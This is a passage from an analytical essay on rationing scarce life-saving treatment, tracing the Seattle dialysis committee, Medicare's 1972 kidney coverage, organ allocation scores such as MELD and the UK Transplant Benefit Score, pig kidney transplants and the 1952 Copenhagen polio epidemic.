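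The surgeon told Alexander that the committee seriously discussed drawing straws at its first meeting and that he was almost ready to vote for it, though he described it as a way for the members to make things easy on themselves. A better argument for a lottery is that it would have given each candidate the same chance without requiring anyone to estimate what a chemist was worth compared with an aircraft worker. The doctors had already removed the people they expected to do badly, and everyone left would die without treatment. The state official admitted that the members were choosing among them on a "virtually intuitive basis", with too little information. A lottery would also have settled the case the banker dreaded, in which two candidates matched on every point.

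The labour leader reasonably objected that a patient who gave up the diet or lost the will to continue would waste a place that could have saved someone else. Scribner also thought dialysis was a poor treatment for people who could not look after their tubes or avoid salt. These are reasons to screen candidates for their ability to keep to the treatment and then draw lots, but not to rank them by education. The claims of dependent children are harder to set aside, since the children would suffer from a parent's death and would have had no say in the draw. A lottery would have been fairer to the candidates in one respect, but it would not have saved more of them.

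### Scribner's arithmetic

Dialysis was a halfway technology in Lewis Thomas's sense. It kept patients alive without curing their kidney failure, so each patient needed a place for life. With nine places in Seattle and each patient living ten years on dialysis, a place would come free only about every thirteen months.

In 1965 Scribner worked out what this meant for the whole country. Counting only people aged fifteen to forty-five, he expected about twenty-five new patients a year for every million Americans, or about 5,000 in all. If each lived for ten years on dialysis, the country would eventually have

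5,000 patients a year × 10 years = 50,000 patients.

He called this a staggering number. A country starting from nothing would need those places only gradually. If every patient lived exactly ten years, there would be 5,000 patients after one year, 25,000 after five and 50,000 after ten, when deaths would begin to match new arrivals. If instead a tenth of the patients died each year, which also gives an average of about ten years, the total after *n* years would be 50,000 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ), or about 33,000 after ten years and 44,000 after twenty. Either way, the number of patients, and so the bill, would keep rising long after new cases had levelled off.

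At the Seattle centre's cost of $10,000 per patient per year, treating 50,000 patients would have cost $500 million a year. Scribner hoped home dialysis would bring this below $5,000 each, or $250 million in total. Home treatment had started with a teenage girl whom the centre had turned down because of her age. Albert Babb, an engineering professor who knew her father, led a team that worked evenings and weekends and built a machine for a single patient in about three months. In 1967, when it was short of money, the centre began training all new patients to treat themselves at home and made its existing patients do the same. Blagg calls this draconian but says the patients did extremely well, and that many led fuller lives because they could set their own schedules.

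### How Congress ended the selection

The Seattle committee stopped choosing patients in 1971, before any national law. By then Washington State had enough money to treat everyone doctors referred. Dialysis was also growing quickly elsewhere in the country. Rettig writes that fewer than 1,000 Americans were on dialysis around 1967 and about 10,000 by the time Congress acted in 1972. The Institute of Medicine's *Kidney Failure and the Federal Government* (1991) also gives a figure of about 10,000, but for July 1973, when federal payments began, and 15,993 for a year later. With numbers rising this fast, 10,000 is unlikely to be right for both dates, so the total for 1972 is uncertain.

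In 1972 Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, covered only people aged sixty-five and over, but Congress was about to extend it to disabled people. On 30 September, Senator Vance Hartke of Indiana proposed an amendment that would treat people with permanent kidney failure as disabled, so that Medicare would cover them too. The Senate debated it for about half an hour and passed it by 52 votes to 3. The amendment became Section 299I of the Social Security Amendments, which President Nixon signed a month later. The section covered people insured under Social Security, along with their spouses and dependent children, and paid for transplants as well as dialysis.

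Rettig credits the law more to steady lobbying by the National Kidney Foundation and an argument among Senate Finance Committee staff than to Shep Glazer, a patient who underwent dialysis in front of a House committee in 1971. Rettig calls the popular story crediting Glazer a myth. The session lasted about five minutes, and the attending doctor cut it short because Glazer's heart had gone into a dangerous rhythm. In the staff argument, Jay Constantine, the senior health aide, asked why Congress should favour kidney patients over people who needed long treatment for cancer. His colleague James Mongan, a physician, replied that kidney failure was the one case in which only money separated people from death.

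Among the more than nine in ten Americans whom Social Security covered, medically suitable patients no longer competed for a machine. The choice that the Seattle committee had faced was gone even by a demanding standard, because people with the same need as those once refused now received treatment, and they have continued to receive it for more than fifty years. Americans without Social Security coverage still had no such guarantee, and in 1991 the Institute of Medicine urged Congress to include them.

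It is harder to say whether anyone with an equally strong claim lost out. No one fully answered Constantine's question about cancer. Many in Congress expected to pass national health insurance within a few years, which would have made the special treatment of kidney patients temporary, but Congress never passed it. Rettig thinks the law seems, in retrospect, to have been unfair to patients with comparable claims. Unlike the Seattle candidates, any people who would have lived if Congress had spent the money on another disease cannot be identified.

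### The dispute over cost

Hartke told the Senate that the programme would cost about $75 million in its first full year and $250 million a year by the end of the fourth. His figures came from the National Kidney Foundation, and the low estimates for dialysis came mostly from Scribner, who assumed that patients would treat themselves at home. The government's actuaries, who had two days' warning, initially guessed that the programme would cost between $100 million and $500 million in the first year and several times that later. They did not publicise their estimates, so Hartke's figures stood unchallenged until the New York Times attacked them in January 1973. Rettig concludes that Hartke seriously understated the cost.

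Many people later assumed the actuaries had made the same mistake. King (1994), in *Original vs. actual results*, defended them by comparing their forecasts with what Medicare spent. He was chief actuary of the agency that ran Medicare and had been a junior actuary in 1972, so he was also defending former colleagues.

| Fiscal year | Forecast ($ million) | Spent ($ million) | Spent ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
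| 1974 | 98 | 99 | 1.01 |
| 1977 | 242 | 267 | 1.10 |
| 1980 | 481 | 488 | 1.01 |
| 1985 | 1,293 | 1,094 | 0.85 |
| 1990 | 2,326 | 1,861 | 0.80 |

The later figures are less impressive than they look. The actuaries had projected only part of the cost beyond five years, and King filled in the rest by assuming the proportions stayed the same. Congress also cut payments to providers in the 1980s, which helped keep spending below the forecast. Still, the early forecasts were close, and the actuaries had produced them from scratch in less than three days.

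King counts only people who qualified for Medicare because of kidney failure alone. The Institute of Medicine reports that Medicare spent $229 million in 1974, $641 million in 1977 and $3 billion in 1988 on *all* its kidney failure patients, including those already covered because of age or disability. King says such totals should not be compared with the forecast, because the costs of older and disabled patients belonged in other estimates. Rettig agrees that the forecast covered only people under sixty-five, but he regards this as its weakness. Very few older people were on dialysis in 1972, but the law paid for new centres, which then treated older patients as well. The actuaries left out the costs this would add.

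King and Rettig can both be right, since King shows that the actuaries priced the amendment well and Rettig shows that it had effects beyond the people it named. On King's narrow count, even Hartke's figure of $250 million was close to the $267 million spent in 1977, but on the wider count Medicare spent more than two and a half times what he had told the Senate. The forecasters estimated the cost of the patients they already knew about fairly well, but they missed many of the people who would seek treatment once it was available.

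The price of a session did not drive the growth. Blagg reports that Medicare generally paid slightly less for an outpatient session in 1984 than in 1973, even before allowing for inflation. He also says that Medicare paid generously for treatment in centres and too little for support at home. Dialysis companies made large profits, and the share of patients treating themselves at home fell sharply. Ending selection thus made dialysis easier to get, but for a time it also reduced the use of home dialysis, which had given Seattle's patients the most independence.

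### Older and sicker patients

The programme quickly passed Scribner's figure of 50,000 patients. It had 52,184 by the end of 1979, including some with transplants, and 146,657 by the end of 1989. Scribner's arithmetic was correct, but he had assumed 5,000 new patients a year, and in 1989 there were 40,497. He had counted only people between fifteen and forty-five. The share of new patients over sixty-five rose from 24 per cent in 1978 to 38 per cent in 1988, and the share with diabetes, which had disqualified candidates in Seattle, rose from 21 to 35 per cent.

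This increase is what one would expect if duties grow with ability. Once there was room for older and diabetic patients, doctors found it hard to justify turning them away. Most belonged to groups that had been dying of kidney failure all along without appearing on any list. Blagg attributes the increase directly to federal funding and the end of selection. But the Institute of Medicine's figures for age and diabetes start only in 1978, five years into the programme, and an ageing population or more diabetes could explain part of the later rise.

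We can't tell from one programme's history how much of the growth the law caused. Patient numbers had risen roughly tenfold in the five years or so before it took effect, and might have kept rising on state and private money. Separating the law's effect from that trend requires a comparison, either with Americans whose coverage did not change or with countries, such as Britain and South Africa, that went on rationing dialysis. Dialysis is also an extreme case, and many writers on scarcity chose it because it is so vivid. Few treatments are at once so expensive, effective and permanent, and we can't infer from one example how often other treatments would follow the same course.

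The number of patients has kept growing. The American Kidney Fund (2026) counts 830,910 Americans living with kidney failure. Of these, 557,869 are on dialysis, eleven times Scribner's forecast, and the rest have a transplant. The fund reports 131,561 new cases in 2023. Medicare spent $48.9 billion in 2022, about 7 per cent of its budget, on less than 1 per cent of the people it covers, according to *Value‐Based Model for Vascular Access Management in the End‐Stage Kidney Disease Population*, which cites the US Renal Data System's 2024 report. The article describes this as spending on dialysis, but the figure probably includes much of these patients' other care. MedPAC (2026), the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, puts spending on outpatient dialysis in traditional, government-run Medicare at only $7.6 billion in 2024, including what patients paid themselves.

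### Whether to start

Once nearly everyone could get dialysis, doctors and patients had to ask whether a particular person would be better off on it. This question had hardly come up in Seattle, because the screening excluded anyone for whom the answer was in doubt.

In 2009 Manjula Kurella Tamura and colleagues published a study of 3,702 American nursing-home residents who had started dialysis. As *Dialysis or kidney transplantation in older adults* explains, they used a large database to compare residents' scores on a standard measure of everyday activities, such as washing and dressing, before and after treatment began. The residents declined markedly between three months before starting and three months after, although dialysis should have made them stronger if the build-up of wastes had been causing their weakness. *Personalized Hemodialysis Approaches in Frail Older Individuals* reports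 that only a minority returned to their earlier level. More than half died within a year, according to *Functional status, pre-dialysis health and clinical outcomes among elderly dialysis patients*.

These results don't show that dialysis caused the decline, because the study had no comparison group of similar residents who went without it. *Ageing Renal Patients* notes that the residents were already getting worse rapidly in the three months before they started dialysis, and they might have died sooner without it. But the study does undermine the hope that dialysis would restore a frail person's independence, as it had allowed John Myers, the Seattle businessman, to return to work.

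*Value-based evaluation of dialysis versus conservative care in older patients* (Verberne, Dijkers and colleagues, 2018) compared patients who chose dialysis with those who chose conservative care, which means continued treatment of symptoms and complications without dialysis. The study used the records of 366 people aged seventy or over at one Dutch hospital between 2004 and 2016. All had advanced kidney disease and had received careful counselling about both options. Of these, 240 chose dialysis and 126 chose conservative care.

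Median survival was 4.3 years for patients who chose dialysis and 2.4 years for those who did not, counted from when their kidneys had lost roughly four-fifths of normal function. Among people aged eighty or over, the medians were 2.9 and 2.3 years, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. The difference was also not significant among patients with several other serious illnesses, whose medians were 2.9 and 2.1 years.

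Patients who chose conservative care had about 353 days a year free of hospital visits, compared with 283 for those who chose dialysis. Patients who had started dialysis at the hospital had 191. Ninety-six patients completed a questionnaire about their quality of life. The researchers found no significant difference in general physical or mental health between the 34 on dialysis and the 23 in conservative care, but those on dialysis felt much more burdened by their disease.

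Verberne and colleagues conclude that conservative care gave similar survival and quality of life to dialysis, particularly for the oldest and sickest patients. The survival claim goes further than their data allow. The subgroups were small, so a real benefit of several months could easily have failed to reach statistical significance, and the conservative group as a whole still had a death rate about two-thirds higher than the dialysis group after adjustment for age, sex and other illnesses. The patients also chose their own treatment, and those who declined dialysis were on average six years older. The safer reading is that dialysis probably gave many patients some extra time, less for the oldest, and that treatment took up much of the time they gained.

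Choosing between a longer life on dialysis and more time at home is hard, but often not tragic. A woman of eighty-two who prefers two years mostly at home to a somewhat longer life with three days a week at the hospital wrongs nobody, and neither does a neighbour who decides the other way. Her decision is different from a choice in which one of two people must die. She would still face it if there were plenty of dialysis machines, and better forecasts would only help her see more clearly what she was giving up.

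### When to stop

Alexander had asked in 1962 whether the committee would take a patient off the machine in favour of someone healthier if he had a stroke or developed cancer, and who would decide. Keeping him on meant that another person might die, until places became plentiful and his doctors could consider his interests alone.

Feehally, a kidney specialist, describes patients who have had enough and realise that dialysis is prolonging a miserable end. If the patient, the family and the medical team agree, they stop dialysis, the doctors treat the symptoms, and the patient dies within a week or so. He believes this is ethical and does not want people to call it assisted dying.

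The hardest cases involve patients who can no longer say what they want. The children of a woman with severe dementia may feel that they owe her both every chance to live and relief from needles and long hours on a machine whose purpose she can't understand. In 1962 she would never have been a candidate for dialysis, so her children would not have faced this decision.

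## Case history: organ transplantation

After 1972, Medicare paid for thousands more dialysis places, but money couldn't increase the supply of kidneys in the same way. Each kidney has to come from a living donor who can manage with one, or from someone who has died in circumstances that leave the organs usable. Only a few deaths in every thousand meet that condition, and then the donor or the family has to have agreed. For most of the history of transplantation, the supply of donated organs has therefore been the main limit on the number of transplants.

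### Better operations and longer lists

Surgeons in Boston performed the first lastingly successful transplant in 1954, moving a kidney from one identical twin to the other. Unless the donor was an identical twin, the patient's immune system attacked the new organ. Drugs introduced in the 1960s held off the attack for some patients, but in the late 1970s close to half of the kidneys from dead donors still failed within a year, and few hospitals attempted liver or heart transplants. The British surgeon Roy Calne first gave transplant patients ciclosporin, a drug made from a soil fungus, in 1978, and American regulators approved it in 1983. With ciclosporin, about four in five kidneys from dead donors were soon working after a year, and liver and heart transplants became ordinary treatments.

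An operation that fails half the time suits only patients strong enough to survive the failure. Once transplants usually worked, doctors began referring older people, people with diabetes and people who had been managing on dialysis. The number of Americans waiting for an organ rose from roughly 23,000 in 1991 to about 120,000 in 2013, while the number of transplants each year did not quite double.

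Since then supply has grown faster. Hart, Schladt and Snyder give the American figures for 2013 and 2024 in the *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report*. The last two columns show transplants divided by new listings. These ratios are only a rough guide to a patient's chances, because some people register at more than one hospital and some organs come from relatives.

| Organ | New listings, 2013 | New listings, 2024 | Transplants, 2013 | Transplants, 2024 | Transplants per 100 new listings, 2013 | Transplants per 100 new listings, 2024 |
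|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney | 38,622 | 50,481 | 17,658 | 28,492 | 46 | 56 |
| Liver | 12,008 | 15,395 | 6,455 | 11,458 | 54 | 74 |
| Heart | 4,030 | 6,068 | 2,554 | 4,636 | 63 | 76 |
| Lung | 2,575 | 3,822 | 1,947 | 3,404 | 76 | 89 |

The odds improved for every organ. Hospitals performed 10,834 more kidney transplants in 2024 than in 2013, but they also added 11,859 more people to the kidney list, so the yearly gap between listings and transplants stayed at about 21,000 or 22,000. In the model of induced demand given earlier, the gap stays about the same when r, the number of new claimants per extra unit of supply, is close to one. The comparison doesn't prove that the extra kidneys caused the extra listings, since kidney failure was also becoming more common. For livers, the gap shrank from about 5,600 to 3,900.

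The latest figures are less encouraging. In *U.S. surpasses 49,000 organ transplants while deceased organ donations dip*, the United Network for Organ Sharing, the non-profit that long ran the national system under contract, reports a record 49,064 transplants in 2025. But kidney transplants fell slightly, and the number of deceased donors dropped by 2.5 per cent, the first fall in more than a decade. In early 2026, more than 109,000 Americans were waiting for an organ, according to the Mayo Clinic.

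The number of transplants depends mostly on the supply of donor organs, but also on how many of those organs hospitals use. In 2024, 29.3 per cent of the kidneys recovered from dead donors (about 9,000) went unused, up from 18.2 per cent in 2013. Some would not have helped any patient, but others went to waste because hospitals were wary of imperfect organs or because nobody accepted them in time.

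### From television appeals to formulas

In 1982 Charles Fiske, whose baby daughter Jamie was dying of liver disease, begged a meeting of American paediatricians for help, and the publicity led to a donor. Other parents appealed to newspapers and to the White House. The following year a Virginia doctor, Barry Jacobs, proposed buying kidneys from poor people and reselling them.

Congress responded to both with the National Organ Transplant Act of 1984, which made it a crime to buy or sell organs and set up a national network to match them with patients. In Calabresi and Bobbitt's terms, Congress organised the second-order choice of who gets an organ and ruled out one possible answer to the first-order choice of how many there should be. If payment would bring in more organs, which people still dispute, Congress avoided a taboo tradeoff but made tragic ones more common.

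The network still needed a rule for ranking patients. Until 2002, time on the list counted heavily for livers, so hospitals had reason to register patients before they were very ill. The network then switched to a sickest-first rule based on MELD, the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease, which predicts death within three months from three blood tests:

MELD = 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 6.43.

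Bilirubin is a waste product that a healthy liver clears, INR measures how slowly the blood clots, and creatinine rises when the kidneys fail. Scores run from 6 to 40. A patient with a bilirubin of 6, an INR of 2 and a creatinine of 1.5 scores 25. If her creatinine doubles, she scores 31 and passes everyone in between, however long they have waited.

Germany adopted MELD in 2006. *Benefit in liver transplantation* reports that the average score of patients receiving a liver then rose from 25 to 34, and that survival after transplantation fell, because patients with scores above 30 do worse. German donor numbers also dropped after 2010, so MELD may not explain the whole rise in scores. Still, if surgeons always treat the patient closest to death, some of the deaths they prevent on the waiting list will happen after the operation instead.

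The American formula has since added other terms, including 1.33 extra points for women. *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness*, a review of American organ scores, argues that the bonus has no biological justification and undermines the purpose of an objective score. The usual defence is that women tend to have less muscle and so produce less creatinine, which makes their kidneys look healthier than they are. This seems a fair reason to correct the score, though a better kidney test would make the correction unnecessary.

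Geography was another source of dispute. Around 2020 the network began sharing livers over wider areas so that the sickest patients had a better chance wherever they lived. Carollo (2023) found that transplants then fell sharply in some Southern and Midwestern states with high death rates from liver disease, and rose sharply in New York and California. Patients with equally urgent scores may have had more equal chances afterwards, but this comparison leaves out people who have no score because they are too poor or live too far from a hospital to get on the list.

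American hospitals used to give donated lungs to whoever had waited longest. People with emphysema could often wait because they decline slowly, but many people with scarred lungs died before their turn. In 2005 the national transplant network began ranking patients by a score, T − 2W, where W is the number of days a patient is predicted to live in the next year without a transplant and T is the number predicted in the first year after one. The benefit of the transplant is T − W, and subtracting W a second time gives extra weight to urgency. Typical waits fell from years to months, fewer people died on the list, and survival a year after surgery held steady even though recipients were older and sicker. Part of the improvement came from an increase in available lungs during those years. In 2023 a broader score replaced this one, giving equal weight to survival on the list and survival five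 years after the operation.

The 2014 kidney rules are meant to match how long a kidney will last with how long the patient will live. One index ranks kidneys by how long they are likely to work, and another ranks patients by how long they are likely to live after a transplant, using age, years on dialysis, diabetes and any previous transplant. The best fifth of kidneys go first to the fifth of adults with the longest expected survival. Most other patients still rank largely by waiting time, which now runs from the start of dialysis so that nobody loses waiting time because a doctor was slow to refer them. After the change, people whose antibodies rule out almost every donor received many more kidneys because the new rules gave them extra priority, while people over sixty-five received a smaller share.

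One country thus uses different moral rules for different organs, which the review's title criticizes as "inconsistent". But some of the difference makes sense. Dialysis can keep a kidney patient alive for years, and no machine does the same for a patient with a failing liver, so a kidney rule can more easily consider who will gain most.

### Two patients and one liver

Suppose a liver becomes available that would suit two people. Ellen, who is 62, would live about nine months without a transplant and about twelve years with one. Finn, who is 34, would live about two years and five months without a transplant and thirty years with one. Ellen joined the waiting list four months ago, and Finn joined fourteen months ago.

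| Rule | Ellen | Finn | Who gets the liver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency: survival without a transplant | 9 months | 29 months | Ellen |
| Waiting time | 4 months | 14 months | Finn |
| Benefit: years gained over a lifetime | 11.3 | 27.6 | Finn |
| Benefit: years gained within the next five | 3.7 | 2.1 | Ellen |

(The last row assumes that each of them would live, on average, about four and a half of the next five years with the new liver.)

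As in Perry and Zarsky's cases, better forecasts would not settle the matter. The difference between the last two rows is harder to anticipate. Both measure benefit, and they differ only because one stops counting it after five years.

### Britain's benefit score

British hospitals used to receive livers from their own regions and chose among their own patients, mostly by need. Since March 2018, a national computer system has offered most livers from brain-dead donors to named patients. Under NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), people who may die within days come first, ranked by when they registered, followed by a few small groups. The software then makes a random draw, and one time in ten it offers the liver to patients whose suffering the allocation score measures poorly, ranked by waiting time.

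The other nine times, it uses the Transplant Benefit Score. For every patient with a compatible blood group and a weight within twenty kilograms of the donor's, the software estimates how much of the next five years the patient would live without a transplant, and how much with this liver. The score is the second estimate minus the first. The policy lists sixteen facts about the patient, such as age, blood tests and tumour size, and six about the donor and the match.

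This is the fourth rule in the table, and it has the expected effect. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues explain in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that, with a transplant, nearly all groups of patients have an expected survival of about four and a half years within the five-year window. The second estimate therefore hardly distinguishes between patients, and the score, though designed to measure benefit, depends mostly on urgency, or how soon each patient would die without a transplant. Younger patients tend to survive longer without one, so they rank lower.

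A patient group had warned officials of this in 2015. It pointed out that the five-year cap left out most of the years a young person stood to gain, and that waiting also deprived young people of the chance to have a career and a family. The designers had chosen five years because they had data for only that long.

Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with several genetic conditions, found out by accident that the score existed, according to a Financial Times investigation retold by Narayanan and colleagues. When she asked the health service how it worked, staff repeatedly told her that she wouldn't understand. She learned that no doctor could override the score and that she had no right of appeal. The seven members of the Seattle committee, by contrast, could change their minds. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that nobody under 45 could score high enough for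 priority, no matter how ill they were.

NHS Blood and Transplant replied that this was wrong. Over three years, 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score, and another 285 through other routes. This refutes the claim that nobody had, but it doesn't show that the score is unbiased. To judge whether 133 is a fair number, we would need to know how many people of that age were waiting and how ill they were.

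The stronger defence is that the scheme saves lives. Allen, Taylor and colleagues, some of whom designed the scheme, found in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in its first two years, that people lived longer after joining the list, and that survival after surgery did not worsen. Measuring survival from the day a patient joins the list is the right test, since a scheme could otherwise improve its results by refusing the sickest. But Britain moved from regional to national sharing of livers the same day it introduced the score, and Narayanan and colleagues suspect that sharing accounts for much of the improvement.

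Later results are also more mixed. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports that before 2018, 10 to 11 per cent of patients died or became too ill for surgery within a year of joining the list. Since then, the figure has ranged from 6 to 12 per cent. The pandemic disrupted some of those years, so the rule may not have caused the worst results.

There is also a moral argument for giving this liver to Ellen, which the critics overlook. Finn will probably be offered another liver before he dies if he misses this one, but Ellen may not. This is a good argument for prioritizing urgency, but it doesn't support a score that officials presented to patients as a measure of how much each would gain.

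The score also had a plainer fault, which Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) showed in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* by adding cancer to the records of simulated patients with liver disease. The patients' chance of being offered a liver fell, because the score predicted that cancer would help them survive without a transplant, in some cases for twice as long. Real cancer patients rarely received livers through the score in its first three years, and they were 58 per cent more likely than other patients to leave the list because they had died or deteriorated. Narayanan and colleagues trace the error to the use of separate statistical models, built from different data, for patients with and without cancer.

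Officials updated the score's estimates in October 2022, which corrected the cancer problem, and in May 2023 they stopped counting whether a patient was in hospital. They kept the five-year cap. A review committee proposed larger changes in a draft of September 2025. The draft recommended a simpler score based on need, including quality of life, with no unadjusted use of age, according to *NLOS*, a response from PSC Support, a charity for people with a liver disease that often strikes in early adulthood. Patients would be able to see how the score worked and to appeal. The charity welcomed this but complained that adjustments agreed earlier had gone more than five years without being implemented. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Medical Director Bulletin* names Ian Rowe, a co-author of the cancer study, as one of the redesign's two leaders. The policy that took effect in October 2025 still used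 the benefit score.

Better prediction made this dispute possible. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* explains that most countries relied on urgency partly because nobody could forecast survival after a transplant with much confidence. Once forecasts improve, officials have to decide whether to use them, what period they should cover, and which facts about a patient's life they should include. The article also considers predictions of behaviour, such as whether a patient will start drinking again, which committees did not have to take a position on while such predictions were guesswork.

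### Finding more organs

A woman may want to give her husband a kidney that his body would reject. If another couple has the same problem, and each donor is compatible with the other's partner, the donors can swap recipients in a paired exchange. American hospitals began arranging these swaps in 2000, and they now provide more than a thousand transplants a year. Congress had to clarify in 2007 that a swap does not count as selling an organ. Surgeons often operate on both pairs at once, because nobody can force a donor to donate after her husband has received his kidney.

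A stranger who offers a kidney to anyone can also start a chain, in which each patient's willing donor gives to the next patient. This produces more transplants than giving the stranger's kidney to the first person on the ordinary list. But that person may have no willing donor, and he waits longer so that patients who have one can be treated. Unless chains regularly end by giving a kidney to someone on the list, they favour patients who already had an advantage.

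Most deceased donors used to be people whose brains had died while machines kept their blood flowing. In donation after circulatory death, doctors withdraw life support from a patient who is not expected to recover, wait for the heart to stop, wait a few more minutes, and then remove the organs. In 2024 such donors made up 7,284 of America's 16,989 deceased donors. They supplied 27 per cent of transplanted livers, up from 5 per cent in 2013, and 17 per cent of hearts, up from none. According to British policy, these livers carry about twice the usual risk of failure, so a patient offered one has to decide whether to accept it or wait for a better one.

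The method also creates a conflict for hospital staff, who must care for a dying patient whose organs can spoil if death is slow. In July 2025 the American health department published an investigation of the organisation that recovers organs in Kentucky. It examined 351 planned donations that had not gone ahead and found that at least 28 of the patients might not have been dead when the recovery process began. The department ordered reforms and threatened to close the organisation.

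California Insider's *Kidney Transplants Drop Amid Increased Organ Donation Oversight* reports that thousands of people took their names off donor registers that August. It also cites a kidney charity's suggestion that recovery organisations had become more cautious under scrutiny. Either could explain the fall in donors in 2025, though UNOS says only that the decline "needs to be better understood". If either did, an effort to protect dying patients deprived other patients of transplants, at least for a time. That would not have been a good reason to leave the abuses alone, and a system that lost the public's trust would have even fewer donors.

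American regulators have also acted against skipping patients on the transplant waiting list. When a kidney is deteriorating and one hospital after another declines it, the people placing it sometimes skip down the list to a hospital that will accept it. This may save the kidney, but it passes over patients who were next in line. *Organ Transplant System Sees Reforms and New Safeguards* reports that the government launched a public dashboard in August 2025 to track when organs are placed out of order.

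Surgeons traditionally carried organs on ice. With machine perfusion, they can now pump blood or nutrients through an organ outside the body, which gives doctors time to test it. King's College Hospital in London carried out the first liver transplant of a British pilot programme for organs that hospitals would otherwise have rejected. *King's perform the first liver transplant through a new transplantation programme* (2026) estimates that a full programme could add up to 200 liver transplants a year. That is about a fifth of the number of adults who joined Britain's non-emergency liver list in 2024/25 (932).

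A related method restarts blood flow inside the donor. A machine pumps oxygenated blood through the liver for two hours before surgeons remove it, so that the organ can recover and doctors can see how well it works (British Liver Trust, *Potential for hundreds more liver transplants*, 2026). The ethical difficulty is that doctors have just declared the donor dead because circulation stopped. Surgeons block the vessels to the brain so that it gets no blood. Supporters say the donor remains dead, while critics, including the American College of Physicians in 2021, say the surgeons are undoing the condition that defined the death. Britain's medical guidance body backed the technique in July 2026. Its announcement, *Novel life-saving liver procedure recommended, potentially enabling hundreds more transplants*, notes that only about three of the ten British retrieval centres used it regularly,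 so a patient's chances could depend on where the donor died.

Hospitals once discarded most organs from donors with hepatitis C. Now that drugs can cure the infection, surgeons offer these organs to uninfected patients and treat the infection afterwards. The patient must agree to be infected and needs to be sure that somebody will pay for the cure. Many of the American donors were young people who had died of opioid overdoses.

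*Pig kidneys.* Every method so far draws on the same limited number of human bodies, and using pigs would avoid this limit. Scientists alter the pig's genes so that the human immune system is less likely to attack the organ. Tim Andrews received a pig kidney in early 2025, and it kept him off dialysis for 271 days, a record according to *A Genetically Modified Pig Kidney Kept a Man Alive* (Kuta, 2026). He later became the first person to go from a pig kidney to a human one. Other early recipients lost their pig kidneys or died within months. In 2025 American regulators cleared the companies United Therapeutics and eGenesis to run formal trials, which will show whether Andrews's result was unusual.

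The researchers quoted in *Pig kidney functions for record 271 days inside man awaiting human transplant* (Miller, 2026) see pig kidneys as a bridge that lets patients avoid dialysis until a human organ is ready. This helps those patients a great deal, but it doesn't increase the supply of human kidneys. If pig kidneys kept a thousand people a year alive and fit for surgery who would otherwise have dropped off the list, a thousand more people would be competing for the same supply. Pig kidneys would take people out of that competition only if they lasted for many years.

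### If kidneys were plentiful

If the trials succeed and pig kidneys come to last as long as human ones, one patient's kidney transplant would no longer make another patient wait, so nobody would have to choose between them. Nor would anyone need an index to decide who should get the best fifth of kidneys.

Even with pig kidneys, meeting the demand for transplants would take longer than the waiting list suggests. About 94,000 Americans are waiting for a kidney, while some 558,000 are on dialysis. Many dialysis patients who aren't on the list are too frail for surgery, but doctors have also kept people off it because they had little hope of reaching the top. If only a quarter of those patients joined, the list would more than double. American surgeons perform about 28,000 kidney transplants a year, so operating theatres and staff would become the next constraint. Money might be less of a problem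 than it was for dialysis, because a human kidney transplant usually costs less than several years on a machine, though nobody yet knows what a pig kidney will cost.

If pig kidneys work but wear out sooner than human ones, human kidneys will stay scarce and somebody will still have to allocate them. Patients who miss out would lose much less than they do now, because they could get a pig kidney instead. A substitute liver would make a bigger difference, since there is no equivalent of dialysis for people who miss out on a liver.

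Even a moderate increase in supply can change which rule seems right. *Liver transplantation in elderly patients* observes that countries with high donation rates have not adopted sickest-first allocation, because their doctors are free to look for the patient who best suits each liver. These doctors still choose between patients, but less is at stake in each decision.

If organs were plentiful, doctors would also have to ask which patients are better off with a transplant. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Comorbidities on the Long-Term Survival Rate of Patients*, studied 1,060 people aged sixty and over at a hospital in Seoul, of whom 165 received a kidney. After accounting for the time patients must survive to receive one, they found no clear difference in survival between transplant and continued dialysis. Patients with heart disease or a previous stroke seemed to do worse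 with a transplant than patients without. The study was small, and larger ones have found that older people do gain years from a transplant. But if some patients do gain nothing, their doctors have been able to avoid a difficult conversation because organs are scarce.

An abundant supply of pig kidneys would remove a conflict that waiting-list figures don't measure. A mother whose brother needs a kidney may feel that she owes him one of hers, but also that she owes it to her children not to take the risk of surgery. If he could get a pig kidney instead, she would not have to choose. In 2025, 7,237 living Americans donated an organ, most of them a kidney.

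The remaining difficulty is that companies raise the pigs in sealed, sterile buildings and kill them for their organs. People who eat pork will find it hard to object, since saving a life is a better reason to kill a pig than providing a meal. But for anyone who thinks a pig has a serious claim not to live and die this way, the conflict between two patients has become one between a patient and a pig, and it grows with every organ supplied.

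## Case history: intensive care

Most people who donate organs after death die on a ventilator, a machine that pushes air into the lungs of someone who can't breathe. Hospitals around the world took up this kind of treatment after a polio epidemic in Copenhagen in 1952.

Polio can paralyse the muscles used for breathing and swallowing. The standard treatment was the iron lung, a steel tank that enclosed the patient's body and drew air into the chest by lowering the pressure around it. *Bjørn Ibsen* (Ángeles-Sistac, Morán-Chorro and Morales-Quinteros, 2024) reports that Copenhagen's Blegdam Hospital had one iron lung and six smaller respirators that fitted around the chest. Between six and twelve patients with respiratory failure arrived every day.

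Lack of knowledge limited treatment in Copenhagen more than the shortage of machines did. More iron lungs would probably have saved few patients, since about 80 per cent of those whose polio affected swallowing died even inside one. The hospital's doctors thought the virus was destroying these patients' brains. Bjørn Ibsen, an anaesthetist whom they called in reluctantly, concluded that most were breathing too weakly to clear carbon dioxide from their blood. A team in Los Angeles had already cut deaths from severe polio from 79 to 17 per cent by adding a device that pushed air into the lungs, but had published the result in a little-known journal.

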